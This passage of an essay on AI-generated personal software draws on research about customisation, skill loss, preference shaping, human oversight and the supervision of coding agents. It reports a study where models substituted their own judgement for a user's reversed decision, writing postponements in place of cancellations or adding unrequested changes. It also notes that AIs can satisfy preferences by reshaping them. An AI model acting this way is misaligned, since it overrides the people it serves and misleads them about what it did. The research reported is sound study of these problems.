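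A slope is also of little use to people who don't know what they can change. *Gradual Generation of User Interfaces as a Design Method for Malleable Software* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI should build a screen in visible layers and let the user return to any of them. In its example, the home page of a video site appears in four layers: the categories of video, the layout, the content of each section and the visual style. A user who wants fewer gaming videos can go back to the categories, and one who dislikes the rounded corners can go back to the style.

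The researchers made similar prototypes for a team calendar and a course website, but they haven't yet tested any of them with users. In Mackay's study only 6% said they didn't know the possibilities, but the true share may be higher, because people can hardly complain about options they've never heard of. The method also relies on a professional designer to choose the layers. Rob's app has no designer, so the AI would have to choose them. The prototypes' layers mostly concern what a page displays, so the rule for splitting the bills would need its own layer.

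### Whether the app should adapt by itself

If people seldom change an app themselves, perhaps it should adapt to how they use it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents a debate on this question that took place at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, where people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. He wanted software to be predictable so that people would take responsibility for what they did with it. Pattie Maes favoured software agents that learn a person's habits and act without waiting for instructions. She argued that people had so much to keep track of that they would have to delegate. She said she wouldn't want to fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

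Maes and Shneiderman ended up fairly close together. Maes called the two approaches complementary and said users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted adaptation "below the table", as when an engine adjusts itself to the temperature and the driver notices only that the car goes. By that standard, the bills app could learn to save its data more efficiently, but it shouldn't move the chores page because Nadia hasn't opened it lately. Maes also said she worked on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page. A mistake would do more harm in an app that guessed at a pay rise and adjusted the couple's shares of the rent.

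Findlater and McGrenere compared the approaches in an experiment with 27 students. Each student made hundreds of selections from three sets of menus, which differed in how the top four items were chosen. In one set these items never changed, in another the software kept replacing them with recently and frequently used items, and in the third the students picked them. The fixed menus were faster to use than the self-adapting ones, and under certain conditions the menus that students arranged were too. Most students preferred the menus they arranged themselves.

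The fixed menus had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers knew what the students would have to select and put the four most frequent items at the top. The researchers also gave the students a break to arrange their menus, so the experiment shows that customising can be worthwhile, but not that people would make time for it.

The researchers left the top of the customisable menus empty because they expected people to be less willing to customise if they found default items there. They didn't test this, but if they were right, an AI-built app that arrives with every choice already made may discourage the later changes that are supposed to make its defaults harmless.

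### Making a change last

A change to ordinary code stays until somebody alters it again. A generative interface may compose a new screen for each request, so an arrangement that Nadia likes today could be gone tomorrow. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Maru*, built a system that carries a user's arrangements over from one screen to the next. It stores four kinds of rule:

- **Partition** groups related items, such as flats in the same neighbourhood.
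- **Hierarchy** puts details under the item they describe.
- **Order** ranks items by what matters most to the user.
- **Vocabulary** records what the user means by a word, such as "affordable" for anything under $1,800 a month.

Twelve people did one assigned task with Maru and another with a version that kept their history as a plain log instead of as rules. They approved or rejected each new screen.

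| Version | Approved in the first half of a session | Approved in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| With rules | 74% | 61% |
| With a plain log | 71% | 33% |

People without the rules sometimes pasted in their old requests and added to them, or stopped asking for new screens. On a task about careers and graduate schools, all six of them ended up with a table, while the six who had the rules got four different kinds of layout. So when a system doesn't keep people's changes, they can end up back with the default however often they ask for something else. Maru ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, though, and a current model might make much better use of a plain log.

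Of the 838 rules that came from users, 97% came from ordinary actions such as sorting a list, deleting an item or typing a request, rather than from writing a rule on purpose. This would suit people like Mackay's participants, who wouldn't set aside time to customise. But learning from every action can produce too many rules. The average number of active rules rose from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last, and the two people with the most rules approved only 33% and 50% of their screens. The system also applied some rules where they made no sense, such as using one person's grouping for picnic venues in the food recommendations.

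Participants felt about equally in control with and without the rules. A household would probably need to see which changes the system still stores and be able to give some of them an end date. If Nadia hides the gardening chores in December, she'll want them back in the spring.

### Going back on an earlier decision

An AI that remembers what people decided may also resist when they change their minds. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), six models talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for a suitable message, such as an email offering Alex the job back.

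Across 270 runs, the models delivered 197 messages. GPT-5.5 delivered all 45 of its messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered only 4 of 45, usually because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When Yang retested five models without the earlier conversation, all five wrote every message. Of the delivered messages, 36% contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, mostly to soften the tone.

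In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. In 36 others, it wrote an email that merely postponed the plan to go public.

Yang then tested whether people would catch such a substitution. In an experiment with 360 people and a scripted assistant, everyone decided to withdraw from an imaginary investment and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Of those 60 people, 45 sent the letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Seven (12%) sent a real cancellation, compared with 88% of the people whose assistant wrote what they had asked for.

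Some of the 45 may have been content with a suspension, because 43% of the people with an obedient assistant also said at the end that they preferred a suspension. Participants couldn't edit the letter directly, and the executive in the first scenario never explained the reversal. An AI may also be more likely to change a chore rule than to help undo a dismissal. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in a bills app.

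If the problem did arise in personalised software, it would be harder to spot, because Rob doesn't read the code, whereas the participants had the whole letter in front of them. Suppose he and Nadia switch to an equal split after years of splitting bills by income. They can check that the AI has made the change by entering a £90 bill, which should now come to £45 each instead of £60 and £30.

They might want one kind of resistance, which is for the AI to hold them to an earlier instruction. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Nadia and Rob could likewise tell the AI not to change the split, or who can see which entries, until both have agreed. Otherwise, Rob can change the household's rules while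 Nadia is at work as easily as he can correct a bad default.

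## What repeated acceptance does to taste and skill

Every way of changing an app depends on somebody noticing that they want something different. Nadia and Rob may notice this less often after a few years of accepting what the AI makes. People often conflate three claims about those who delegate: that they lose the skill of designing, that they lose the ability to judge designs, and that they come to want whatever the AI supplies.

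Each of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Many film critics judge films well but couldn't direct one. Someone with excellent judgement could still grow fond of muted greens after two years of looking at them.

| Claim | What would support it | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| They lose the skill of designing | After months of delegating, they design worse without AI than people who didn't delegate | They design better with AI than without it |
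| They lose the ability to judge | They miss more faults, or more often pick a version they later regret | They review designs quickly |
| They come to want what the AI supplies | Their choices move towards the designs they were given, by more than tastes drift anyway | They like AI-made designs |

Researchers should also decide at random who delegates, because people who choose to delegate may differ from the rest to begin with.

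### The skill of designing

Nadia and Rob can't lose a skill they never had, so for them the first claim means a missed chance to learn. Losing skill is a bigger worry for someone like Sloan, who built his family's app by hand.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested what happens to creative work once AI help stops. In one experiment, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for everyday things such as a shoe or a tyre. For three rounds, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played a video game for a minute before a last round alone, in which people who had seen strategies produced less original and less varied ideas than those who'd had no help. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no significant loss.

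The other experiment gave 640 people word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). For three puzzles, some got answers from the AI, some got only hints and some got no help. On two later puzzles without AI, the hints group was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the no-help group (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Again, the answers group did not do significantly worse.

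Anyone worried about delegation would not expect this result, because the harm came from the coaching rather than the finished answers, which are closer to what Rob gets. Kumar and colleagues note that the hints took longer to read and may have tired people out. The experiments may therefore be better evidence against clumsy coaching than for or against delegation.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who could get direct answers from an AI did worse than others once it was taken away. In the largest experiment, the researchers analysed results from 585 people who worked on fractions. About half had an AI that would give the solution on request, until the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who'd had the AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. Those who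 said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

These results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although both had practised fractions without its help. Either this is chance or the people who ignored the AI differed in some way that a short test at the start didn't pick up. The same could be true of the people who asked for answers.

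Neither study involved design. *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In it, 36 people, mostly novices, made adverts for a research group, once with generative AI and once without. After 25 minutes with the AI, they did about as well on tests of creative thinking as after working without it. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect. For the tests, people solved anagrams and thought of uses for everyday objects, so the study didn't measure whether they made worse adverts afterwards.

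### The ability to judge

The best experiment on judgement is about programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

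The paper is about learning to code, but its quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, and didn't require writing any code. These skills are closer to judging software than to making it. The gap between people with and without AI was widest on finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

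| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
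| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The whole gap therefore comes from the lower-scoring half of the AI users. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so keen learners may have asked more questions. Still, the top row is encouraging for Rob, because those two people let the AI do the work and asked about it afterwards, and he could do the same with the AI's list of choices.

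An AI can also pull people's judgement in a particular direction. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy. After answering, people saw the answer of an AI that classified too many groups as sad. Before they had seen any of the AI's answers, they called about 50% of the groups sad, which was correct. By the last block of 300 trials, they were calling 61% sad, even though they still answered before seeing the AI's answer on each trial. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't shift in this way. When the AI was accurate, people's judgement improved.

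Rob won't get 300 lessons in an evening, and there is no correct answer about muted greens for him to drift from. But the experiment shows that people can absorb an AI's habits without being told to, and participants were often unaware of how much it had influenced them.

If people learn to judge by making things, those who have never made anything are at a disadvantage. In a study of 20 software engineers, *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) found that senior engineers steered AI using instincts they had formed before it existed, while juniors often relied on it too much in unfamiliar work. This suggests that good judgement draws on having made things before, but the seniors also had years of other experience. And Rob doesn't need to have written software to judge a rule for missed chores, because that judgement depends on having lived with Nadia.

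### Deferring on questions of value

Some choices in the app are value judgements, such as whether an equal split is fair. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people handing such judgements to an AI. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

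People's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, they rated this potential moderate if the user regularly treated the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically outsourced moral judgement to it. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together came to 7,883, or about one in 190.

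The researchers found no case where a user's value judgement had clearly been distorted, but they could only have detected one if the user had said so in the same conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The software figure is less reassuring than it looks. Rob asks the AI for an app, not for advice on what would be fair, and the AI chooses an equal split while building it. The researchers filtered out conversations that looked purely technical before rating the rest, so they might never have rated his. They also rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what happens to somebody who defers every week for a year.

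Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off in their sense, because they don't need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference automatically a problem either. By this standard, it's safe for Rob never to learn to lay out a screen, although Nguyen would object if Rob cared about design for its own sake. It would be much worse if Rob stopped asking himself what he thinks he owes Nadia.

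Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Liking the AI's answer is therefore a poor sign that the judgement was the user's own, and he may get little warning when it wasn't.

### Coming to want what the AI supplies

There don't seem to be any experiments on whether using AI-designed software changes what software people want. The evidence comes from pictures, writing and conversation, and much of it shows only that people like what AI makes.

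People can like AI-generated work without any change in their taste. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and named a favourite. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture, compared with the 52% expected by chance. Their hostility evidently hadn't changed their taste, and many of them believed a person had made their favourite. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis of Visual Attention and Preference*, 39 young people who didn't know which adverts were AI-generated chose them over human-made ones about 59% of the time.

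People can also prefer an AI's work as a whole while objecting to parts of it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI. They objected to many of the ways the AI changed how they came across to readers, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about those changes. So Nadia may keep the app and still object to parts of it.

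The longest study of changed preferences lasted four weeks. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI and asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those randomly assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for personal conversations rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It didn't rise among those assigned impersonal topics, so getting used to the software doesn't fully explain the change.

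Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned one. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This happened even among people who had originally asked for a human.

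The change here was in whom people wanted to talk to. The equivalent for Rob would be a growing wish to let the AI decide, which he could develop while still finding the greens dull. Some evidence suggests that an AI can also change people's views on the matter at hand. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier research in which writing with a biased AI assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they held afterwards. But seeing a green design is rather different from writing with an assistant that argues for a position.

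To test properly whether a software default changes taste, researchers could give 200 couples the same app for six months, randomly assigning half a dense first screen and half a roomy one. Everyone would then choose between new screens. If the couples who had used the dense version picked dense screens more often, the default had changed their taste. The test needs two groups because tastes change anyway. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) found that people's ratings of images fluctuated over time by more than an AI's errors in predicting them. The researchers could also tell some couples that a person, rather than an AI, had designed the screen, to see whether that makes a difference.

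Years of seeing typical AI screens could instead make Nadia want something stranger. In the car studies, people who had seen more of the designs came to prefer the unusual ones.

If people's taste moves towards the AI's defaults, the app will fit them better, so a household could end up with an excellent fit because the AI changed what its members wanted. That isn't always bad, since people also grow to like things for good reasons. But it means a good fit after five years is weaker evidence that the AI understood them than a good fit after five weeks.

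### What people may gain

All of this assumes that people would otherwise have designed their software themselves. Sloan would have, but Rob would have downloaded a commercial app and made almost none of its design decisions. For him, answering three questions and comparing two first screens is more practice than the commercial app would have given him.

It is less clear whether he gets better at it. Fu and colleagues had five people from the client organisation and 155 volunteers rate the adverts, and both groups found the AI-supported ones more creative but no more useful. Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants without a technical background lost their new abilities when they lost the AI. That loss matters less for a household that can keep using AI whenever it wants a change.

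Seeing many finished versions might also train people's judgement. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research on design contests, where entrants who could see the leading entries produced better but less original work on average than entrants who couldn't. Strong examples help people work out what is effective, but also fix surface features in their minds. Nadia and Rob don't need originality, so that result seems to suit them. However, the contestants knew which entries were leading. If the AI shows Rob three screens, he has to use them to learn which is best.

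Perhaps the skill moves from making to selecting. Adobe Design's *Taste over haste* argues that as automation removes production work, creative output comes down to taste. Adobe has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such tools, but some of what junior programmers report is similar. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts describe no longer asking senior colleagues how to write something, because the AI answers that. They still ask about the project's conventions, overall structure and business rules, which Nadia and Rob know best. But most of the juniors said they were learning less deeply.

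Selecting from AI suggestions also has weaknesses. Participants in *Reactive Writers* shifted from coming up with ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's, which brought in topics they hadn't planned to write about. They still felt in control, as did the students who built websites. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) proposes that people who see a grid of designs form an impression of the average and are drawn towards it. If that's right, Nadia could look at a wide range of screens and still pick one close to the average. She would do better to decide what she wants the screen to do before looking at any of them.

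### From minutes to years

The measured effects are mostly very short-term. Kumar and colleagues' participants had AI help for a few minutes, Liu and colleagues' for no more than about 15, and Shen and Tamkin's for up to 35. All took the test almost immediately afterwards. Only Shi and colleagues followed people for weeks, but measured a preference rather than a skill.

Any claim about the effects of years of use is therefore a forecast. The losses could build up, especially if people who give up sooner also practise less, which is what Liu and colleagues worry about. They could also fade after a few attempts without help, since some of the drop may come from suddenly losing the AI. Researchers can't easily settle this with the data they have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure whether people learn only on a small scale, while usage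 records cover far more people but mostly show what they do with skills they already have. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

The effect also depends on how much people delegate. Nadia and Rob might spend three or four hours a year on their app, which is unlikely to change anyone's taste much. The risk is greater if the AI also plans their meals, furnishes their flat and writes their messages to each other, but the app contributes only a small part of that risk.

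They could do a rough check each January, when the app asks about their incomes. Before looking at alternatives, Nadia could sketch how she would like the app's first screen to look. If she can think only of the one she already has, it may suit her, or she may have stopped imagining others. Using a different screen for a week would help her tell which.

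## The parallel with human oversight of automated decisions

Nadia sketches her screen before she looks at alternatives so that the AI's version doesn't shape her answer. People who check automated decisions at work have a similar problem, which researchers have studied for much longer. A loan officer may see the software's recommendation to refuse an application, or a doctor its suggested diagnosis, before forming their own judgment. Human oversight means that somebody reviews the recommendation and can change it.

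### What makes a review more than a signature

The reviewer is meant to catch the software's mistakes and consider circumstances it ignores, such as an applicant having been in hospital when they missed payments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for this kind of review. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by having someone sign whatever the software recommends.

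None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three requirements in them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the software reaches its results, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the recommendation. Weighing that information takes time. Green also criticises these policies for lacking a clear measure of success, which suggests that reviewers need a standard to judge against. For example, a loan officer can't tell whether a refusal is wrong without knowing what risks the bank accepts.

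### How reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow bad advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't alert them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. Training and instructions didn't prevent it. People also monitored automation less well while doing other tasks, and simple practice didn't fix that.

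In Green's examples from government, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So a reviewer who disagrees with the software isn't necessarily reviewing it well.

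Explaining the software to reviewers doesn't reliably help. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their software's mistakes. In some experiments, results also improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion, which is roughly what Nadia does with her sketch.

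Green also objects that a reviewer who can't catch errors may do harm, because everyone else relaxes and the reviewer takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks agencies should have to justify using such software at all, with evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before they adopt it.

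### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use for hiring. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they're running. As far as is appropriate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
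- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

No provider has to comply with this yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force six days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The December 2027 date applies to loan decisions about individuals.

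The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias looks weak if instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately deal with two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting where people use it. It's also unclear how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is "effective" as an unsolved problem.

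Article 14 won't protect Nadia and Rob. A bills app is presumably not high-risk, and the Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents are a closer match for Rob than judges are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of these programmers in August and September 2026. They have to check both the code the agent writes and the actions it proposes, such as running a command, reading a file of passwords or connecting to an outside service. An action can delete or expose data and leave no trace in the finished code.

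About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, which isn't significantly different from the 67% of other developers who said so. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets, which 21% often approved without close review, and least careful about internet access and connected tools (36%).

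Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problems. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is only a correlation, and the data are self-reported. The percentages also don't measure mistakes, since it can be sensible to approve a familiar command without close review.

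Developers who inspected diffs (listings of exactly what changed in the code) were less likely to approve actions without close review in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. Perhaps people review better when they have something specific to look at.

The freedom developers gave their agents also depended far more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities only 2.1%, though most of the variation was due to neither. If users of personalised software are similar, someone who approves colours without looking will probably also approve how their bank records are stored without looking.

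Anthropic's February 2026 data on Claude Code show that users' approval habits change with experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and watch for problems instead.

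Growing trust may not explain all of this shift. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the shift may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, copy published by The Greek Courier) acknowledges. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all of them were harmless. For the same reason, some of the official guidance in Green's survey is wrong to treat frequent agreement with software as a sign that nobody is really deciding.

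In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) looked at the whole process of supervision. They watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they worked. Starting from an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, they arrived at seven stages:

1. **Plan:** the developer writes down the goal, the limits and what would count as success.
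2. **Monitor:** the developer watches the agent work.
3. **Wait:** the developer does something else while the agent works.
4. **Review:** the developer compares the result with what they wanted.
5. **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
6. **Manual fix:** the developer corrects it without the agent.
7. **Update assets:** the developer saves what they learned in files that guide the agent next time.

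The older model had no separate review stage. One developer explained that agents need one because a plan can't include everything you intend, so the agent guesses the rest, and you see its guesses only when you look at the result. Rob's one-sentence request left the agent to guess almost everything, so nearly all of his supervision has to happen at review. He also can't fix most things by hand.

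Park and colleagues then read 102 Reddit threads in which developers discussed their agents. Many developers put more effort into planning to have less to correct, had other agents do some of the reviewing, or turned a correction they kept repeating into a permanent instruction. Nadia could make "never show debts in red" a permanent instruction. The researchers didn't measure which practices work. They expect reviewing design will rely more on human judgement than reviewing code does, because automatic tests can't settle whether a screen looks good.

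### The same conditions for a generated design

Rob meets some of the conditions for meaningful oversight better than a loan officer does.

| Condition | Loan officer | Rob approving the app |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows what information the software uses and what it leaves out | Knows which choices the app contains |
| Time | Can read the file before signing | Has all the time he wants, but nothing prompts him to use it |
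| Authority | Can overrule the software without getting into trouble | Can overrule anything, though Nadia may have to go through him |
| Standard | The bank's lending rules, and later whether borrowers repay | What he and Nadia would choose after trying the alternatives |

Understanding is his weakest point, because a finished app doesn't show which decisions went into it. A written record of decisions, like Aporia's, would give him something specific to review, much as a diff does for a developer. He might not review it even if he has time. The students who built websites had plenty of time and still let some results pass without voicing a judgement.

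### Where the parallel breaks down

When a loan officer wrongly approves an automated refusal, the applicant suffers the consequences, which is a large part of why governments insist on review. Nobody needs to make Rob review his background colour, because he is the one who has to look at it and he is entitled not to care.

But the app affects Nadia too. If Rob approves a version that shows him everything she spends, she bears the consequences of his decision, as the applicant does. Several of the laws in Green's survey let people ask for a human review after an automated decision has gone against them. Green objects that this leaves the injured person to discover the problem and complain, when the harm may already have happened. Nadia would have to do the same if she had to find the setting herself and ask Rob to change it. Anything that exposes her spending should require her approval before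 the app goes live.

Taste also has no agreed right answer, whereas research on automation bias mostly depends on having one, such as whether a face in a photograph belongs to the suspect. Rob and Nadia can disagree about muted greens without either being wrong, so the evidence that people override software badly doesn't carry over to colours. Green borrows a puzzle from the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge, that organisations adopt automation because it outperforms people and then ask those same people to check it. This puzzle doesn't carry over either, because the AI isn't better than Rob at knowing what he likes.

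He can still make something like an error of commission, by accepting a screen that he would have rejected after trying another, and he may never find out. A bank eventually learns which of its borrowers repaid, but the couple get no such evidence unless they try the alternative.

Finally, Rob can undo most design decisions, whereas a defendant who spends a week in jail because of a bad risk score can't get the week back. So it's reasonable for Rob to approve a screen quickly, although undoing only helps with mistakes that somebody notices. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 19% of the answers mentioned being able to undo mistakes or limit the damage.

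### Choices the user can't see

Suppose the AI puts the couple's records in an online database and forgets to restrict access, so that anyone who finds the address can read them. The app looks and works exactly as it would if the records were locked. (This is invented, like the rest of the household's troubles.)

The reasons for relaxing about colours don't apply here. Rob and Nadia both want to keep strangers from reading their bills, so there is a right answer. A leak would harm Nadia as well as Rob, and nobody can take back a copy that a stranger has already made. Bainbridge's puzzle also applies, since the AI knows far more about database security than the person who is supposed to check its work. If Rob approves this app after looking at the screens, his approval is a formality because he hasn't checked the app's security.

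Asking him to review more carefully won't help much. Green's proposal for government agencies suggests a better approach, putting the burden on whoever supplies the system. A platform that hosts AI-built apps could refuse to publish one with open records, whatever the user clicked. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that agents should carry out low-risk actions freely, ask before risky ones, be blocked from certain others, and preview what an action will change. These ideas are sensible but still need testing.

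Rob can do a little checking himself. Some of the developers on Reddit have a model from a different company check the first one's work, because they expect the two to miss different problems. He could ask a second AI to try to read the household's records without signing in, which would give him a result he can understand, unlike asking whether the app is secure.

A permission request can even make his position worse. If the platform asks "Allow public access?" and he taps yes because he wants to get on with it, the company can later point to the tap, much as Detroit's police chief pointed to his investigators. In Wu and colleagues' survey of professional developers, 46% were also concerned about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

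### Whether AI should satisfy, infer or help form preferences

Oversight works best when the reviewer's standard doesn't come from the system under review. Rob judges the app by what he likes, and the app may gradually change what he likes. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with people's values, disagree about what an AI should do in this situation. It could satisfy the preferences people state, infer the ones they haven't stated, or help people work out what they prefer.

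Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats people as trying to satisfy their preferences and aims AI at satisfying those preferences for them. A common way to infer preferences from behaviour is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of that option)

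Here β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost never make a mistake. If β is 2 and Rob values one way of splitting the bills one unit more than the other, he will pick his favourite about 88% of the time. If the AI starts with no information about which split he prefers and he keeps the equal one, it should be about 88% confident that he prefers it.

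That calculation assumes he compared the two. If he never noticed the choice, he would have kept the equal split whichever he preferred, and the AI's estimate should still be 50%. An AI that counts every untouched default as a preference will become more and more confident about things its users have never thought about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that allow for people's limited time and attention and give more weight to decisions they thought about for longer.

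Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from values and reasons. People judge the options on each value separately, weigh those judgements against each other where they can, and then decide. When splitting the bills, Nadia and Rob might care about equal treatment and about what each can afford. Sometimes people can't weigh such things against each other, and then neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. An AI that gives each split a single score will hide this from Nadia and Rob.

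One repair is to aim at what people would want if they were better informed, which is close to what fit means for software. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't settle what to do when informed preferences change, for instance because people adapt to what is available. If Nadia comes to like dense screens after years of having nothing else, it's hard to say whether the AI should serve her old taste or her new one. Worse, an AI that aims to satisfy current preferences can succeed by changing them.

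*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so counting satisfied preferences can't distinguish systems that respect people from systems that get agreement by shaping what people want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with standards that suit its role instead of with preferences. In their view, a good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or pretend that a hard choice is easy. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. They think optimising for preferences can be fine for narrow tasks where people readily trade one thing off against another, such as buying groceries.

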